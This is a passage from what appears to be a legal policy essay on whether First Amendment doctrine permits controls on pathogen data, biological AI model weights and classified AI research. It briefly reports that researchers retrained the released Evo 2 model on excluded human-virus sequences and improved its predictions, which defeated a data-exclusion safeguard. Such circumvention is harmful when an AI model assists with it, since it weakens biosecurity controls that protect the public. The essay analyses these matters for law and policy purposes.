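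Conditions on grants are also fairly safe from First Amendment challenges. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the government may fund a program and limit what people say within it. In a 2013 case about groups fighting AIDS abroad, it held that the government may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the program. So NIH may require a university to put data from a funded project in a controlled database, but it may not make the grant depend on how the university's privately funded laboratories publish.

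A vague funding condition can fail in court even if it covers only the funded project. NIH once offered Stanford a contract for research on an artificial heart that required approval before researchers published preliminary results. A federal judge struck down the requirement in 1991, partly because its standards were vague. Officials today should worry about the same problem, because even some scientists who want tighter rules think the wording of a new federal policy on risky pathogen research is too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Bloomfield and colleagues also criticize earlier policies as vague and want the board to list the virus families, data types and quantities that each level covers.

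The government can also rely on promises. A researcher who signs an access agreement and then posts the data is like the newspapers that broke their promise in *Cohen v. Cowles*. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up the profits from a book he published without the review he had agreed to.

Funding conditions and promises bind only the people who accept them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes new biosafety rules to replace guidelines that, as Bloomfield and colleagues note, apply only to institutions with NIH grants. A company that pays for its own research can ignore such guidelines. This gap is the best reason for a law that binds everyone, but such a law would be more vulnerable in court because the government could no longer argue that the scientist had accepted its money or terms.

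### Publishing weights

Removing data from training does not protect a model for long if the developer publishes its weights. Evo 2, one of the two models that did worse without virus data, learned from genetic sequences, but its makers left out those from viruses that infect people. They then released the weights. Bloomfield and colleagues report that some of them trained the model further on sequences from those viruses, and that it became better at predicting others it had not seen. The Belfer Center also concludes that withholding data is not enough once the weights are public, and recommends mandatory federal standards for releasing the weights of biological models.

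*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says that biological models cannot judge a user's intent or refuse a request, so the controls around them matter more than they do for a chatbot. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can check who its users are and watch for suspicious requests. Google DeepMind at first offered its protein model AlphaFold 3 only this way but, after scientists complained, gave the weights to noncommercial researchers who asked. The First Amendment does not restrict choices like these by private companies. It is also unlikely to prevent incentives like the one proposed in NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), which asks funders to offer cheap computing to developers who control access.

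A law requiring a license to release model weights is harder to judge. If weights are mostly functional, as the Third Circuit's approach to gun files suggests, the law is ordinary regulation. If they are speech, Mark and Scher consider the license an administrative prior restraint, which courts accept if there are clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a duty on the government to justify a refusal. The board proposed for pathogen data would be a good model for a licensing agency because it would have clear rules, deadlines and an appeal, but Congress would have to add the duty to justify a refusal.

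Mark and Scher think that a requirement to test chatbots for weapons instructions might count as content-based, because the tests examine the content of the chatbots' answers. They think the requirement could survive strict scrutiny if it covered only the most serious risks. The government has an easier case with a biological model that produces sequences for laboratory use than with a chatbot that also discusses politics.

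### Classifying AI research

Some policymakers have suggested classifying research on how to build more capable AI, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear research. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment protects academic research on AI and probably protects commercial research too. A secrecy label on a private scientist's paper would not stop her from publishing it. The government would have to seek a prior restraint in court, as it did over the Pentagon Papers.

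Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that the government would need hard evidence, and that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI comparable to the bomb's. Newer evidence might satisfy a judge about a particular method, but classifying a whole field would still be difficult, because the same training method can improve both a weapon and a translation program, while the hydrogen bomb's design has little civilian use. Prosecuting a scientist after publication would avoid the rule against prior restraints, and Justice Byron White suggested in the Pentagon Papers case that such prosecutions might be possible. But Mark and Scher explain that prosecutors seldom bring cases over nuclear secrets, because a trial can reveal more of them.

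Secrecy can also be voluntary. Before the United States had a nuclear weapons program, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to hold back papers that might have helped Germany. AI companies already keep many methods secret for commercial reasons, and a court might regard this voluntary secrecy as a less restrictive alternative to classification. Universities publish far more, so a classification law would mainly restrict them.

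### The virus genomes

The developer downloaded its fifth collection from public databases, so no secrecy agreement binds it. The rules a legislature might consider would affect it very differently.

| Rule | Who must obey it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| GenBank requires registration for new virus sequences | Anyone who wants them from GenBank | Stands |
| Grant recipients must put new sequences in a controlled database | Grant recipients | Probably stands if the terms are clear |
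| Nobody may publish new high-risk pathogen data without approval | All scientists | Uncertain |
| Nobody may republish sequences that are already public | Everyone | Probably fails |
| Nobody may train a model on virus sequences | Developers | Depends on scope and on whether training is protected |

The *Daily Mail* rule would apply to the ban on republishing, because the developer obtained the genomes lawfully and viruses are a matter of public significance. Preventing a pandemic is an interest of the highest order. But the government would also have to show that punishing the developer is necessary, which would be hard when anyone else could still download the same sequences. It might argue, as it did against *The Progressive*, that the developer had created something new by combining the sequences. That argument would be weak if the developer had only copied them, and stronger if it had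 added its own measurements of what the viruses do.

The approval rule for new data would be easiest to defend at the highest level in the pathogen proposal, which covers data that could help make a pandemic virus more dangerous. Such data might meet Volokh's threshold of tens of thousands of deaths. The lowest restricted level would be much harder to defend as a limit on private scientists, because it covers sequences from any virus that infects an animal, plant or fungus, and most of those viruses don't threaten large numbers of people. Its controls are mild, mainly registration and monitoring, but in *Lamont* the Supreme Court struck down a law that only required people to return a card to receive foreign political mail.

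The ban on training would leave the developer free to read and publish the genomes. If training is only conduct, the government would need just a rational reason for the ban. If training is protected, the developer could argue that the government objects to what the model would learn, a purpose that triggers the First Amendment under Bambauer's test. The government would answer that it wants to prevent an attack and does not care what anyone believes about viruses. It would also have test results showing that models trained without virus data do worse, which is better evidence than Vermont had about pharmacy records. A ban limited to a few high-risk kinds of data, with licenses for vaccine research, might well survive. A ban on every virus sequence would stop far more useful work than the danger justifies and do little about foreign developers, who could train on the same public files.

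Bloomfield and colleagues avoid most of these problems by leaving existing data alone, but this means the developer could keep training on its fifth collection. They also argue that controlling the riskiest new data would make it safer to release models openly, because outsiders would lack the data to retrain them.
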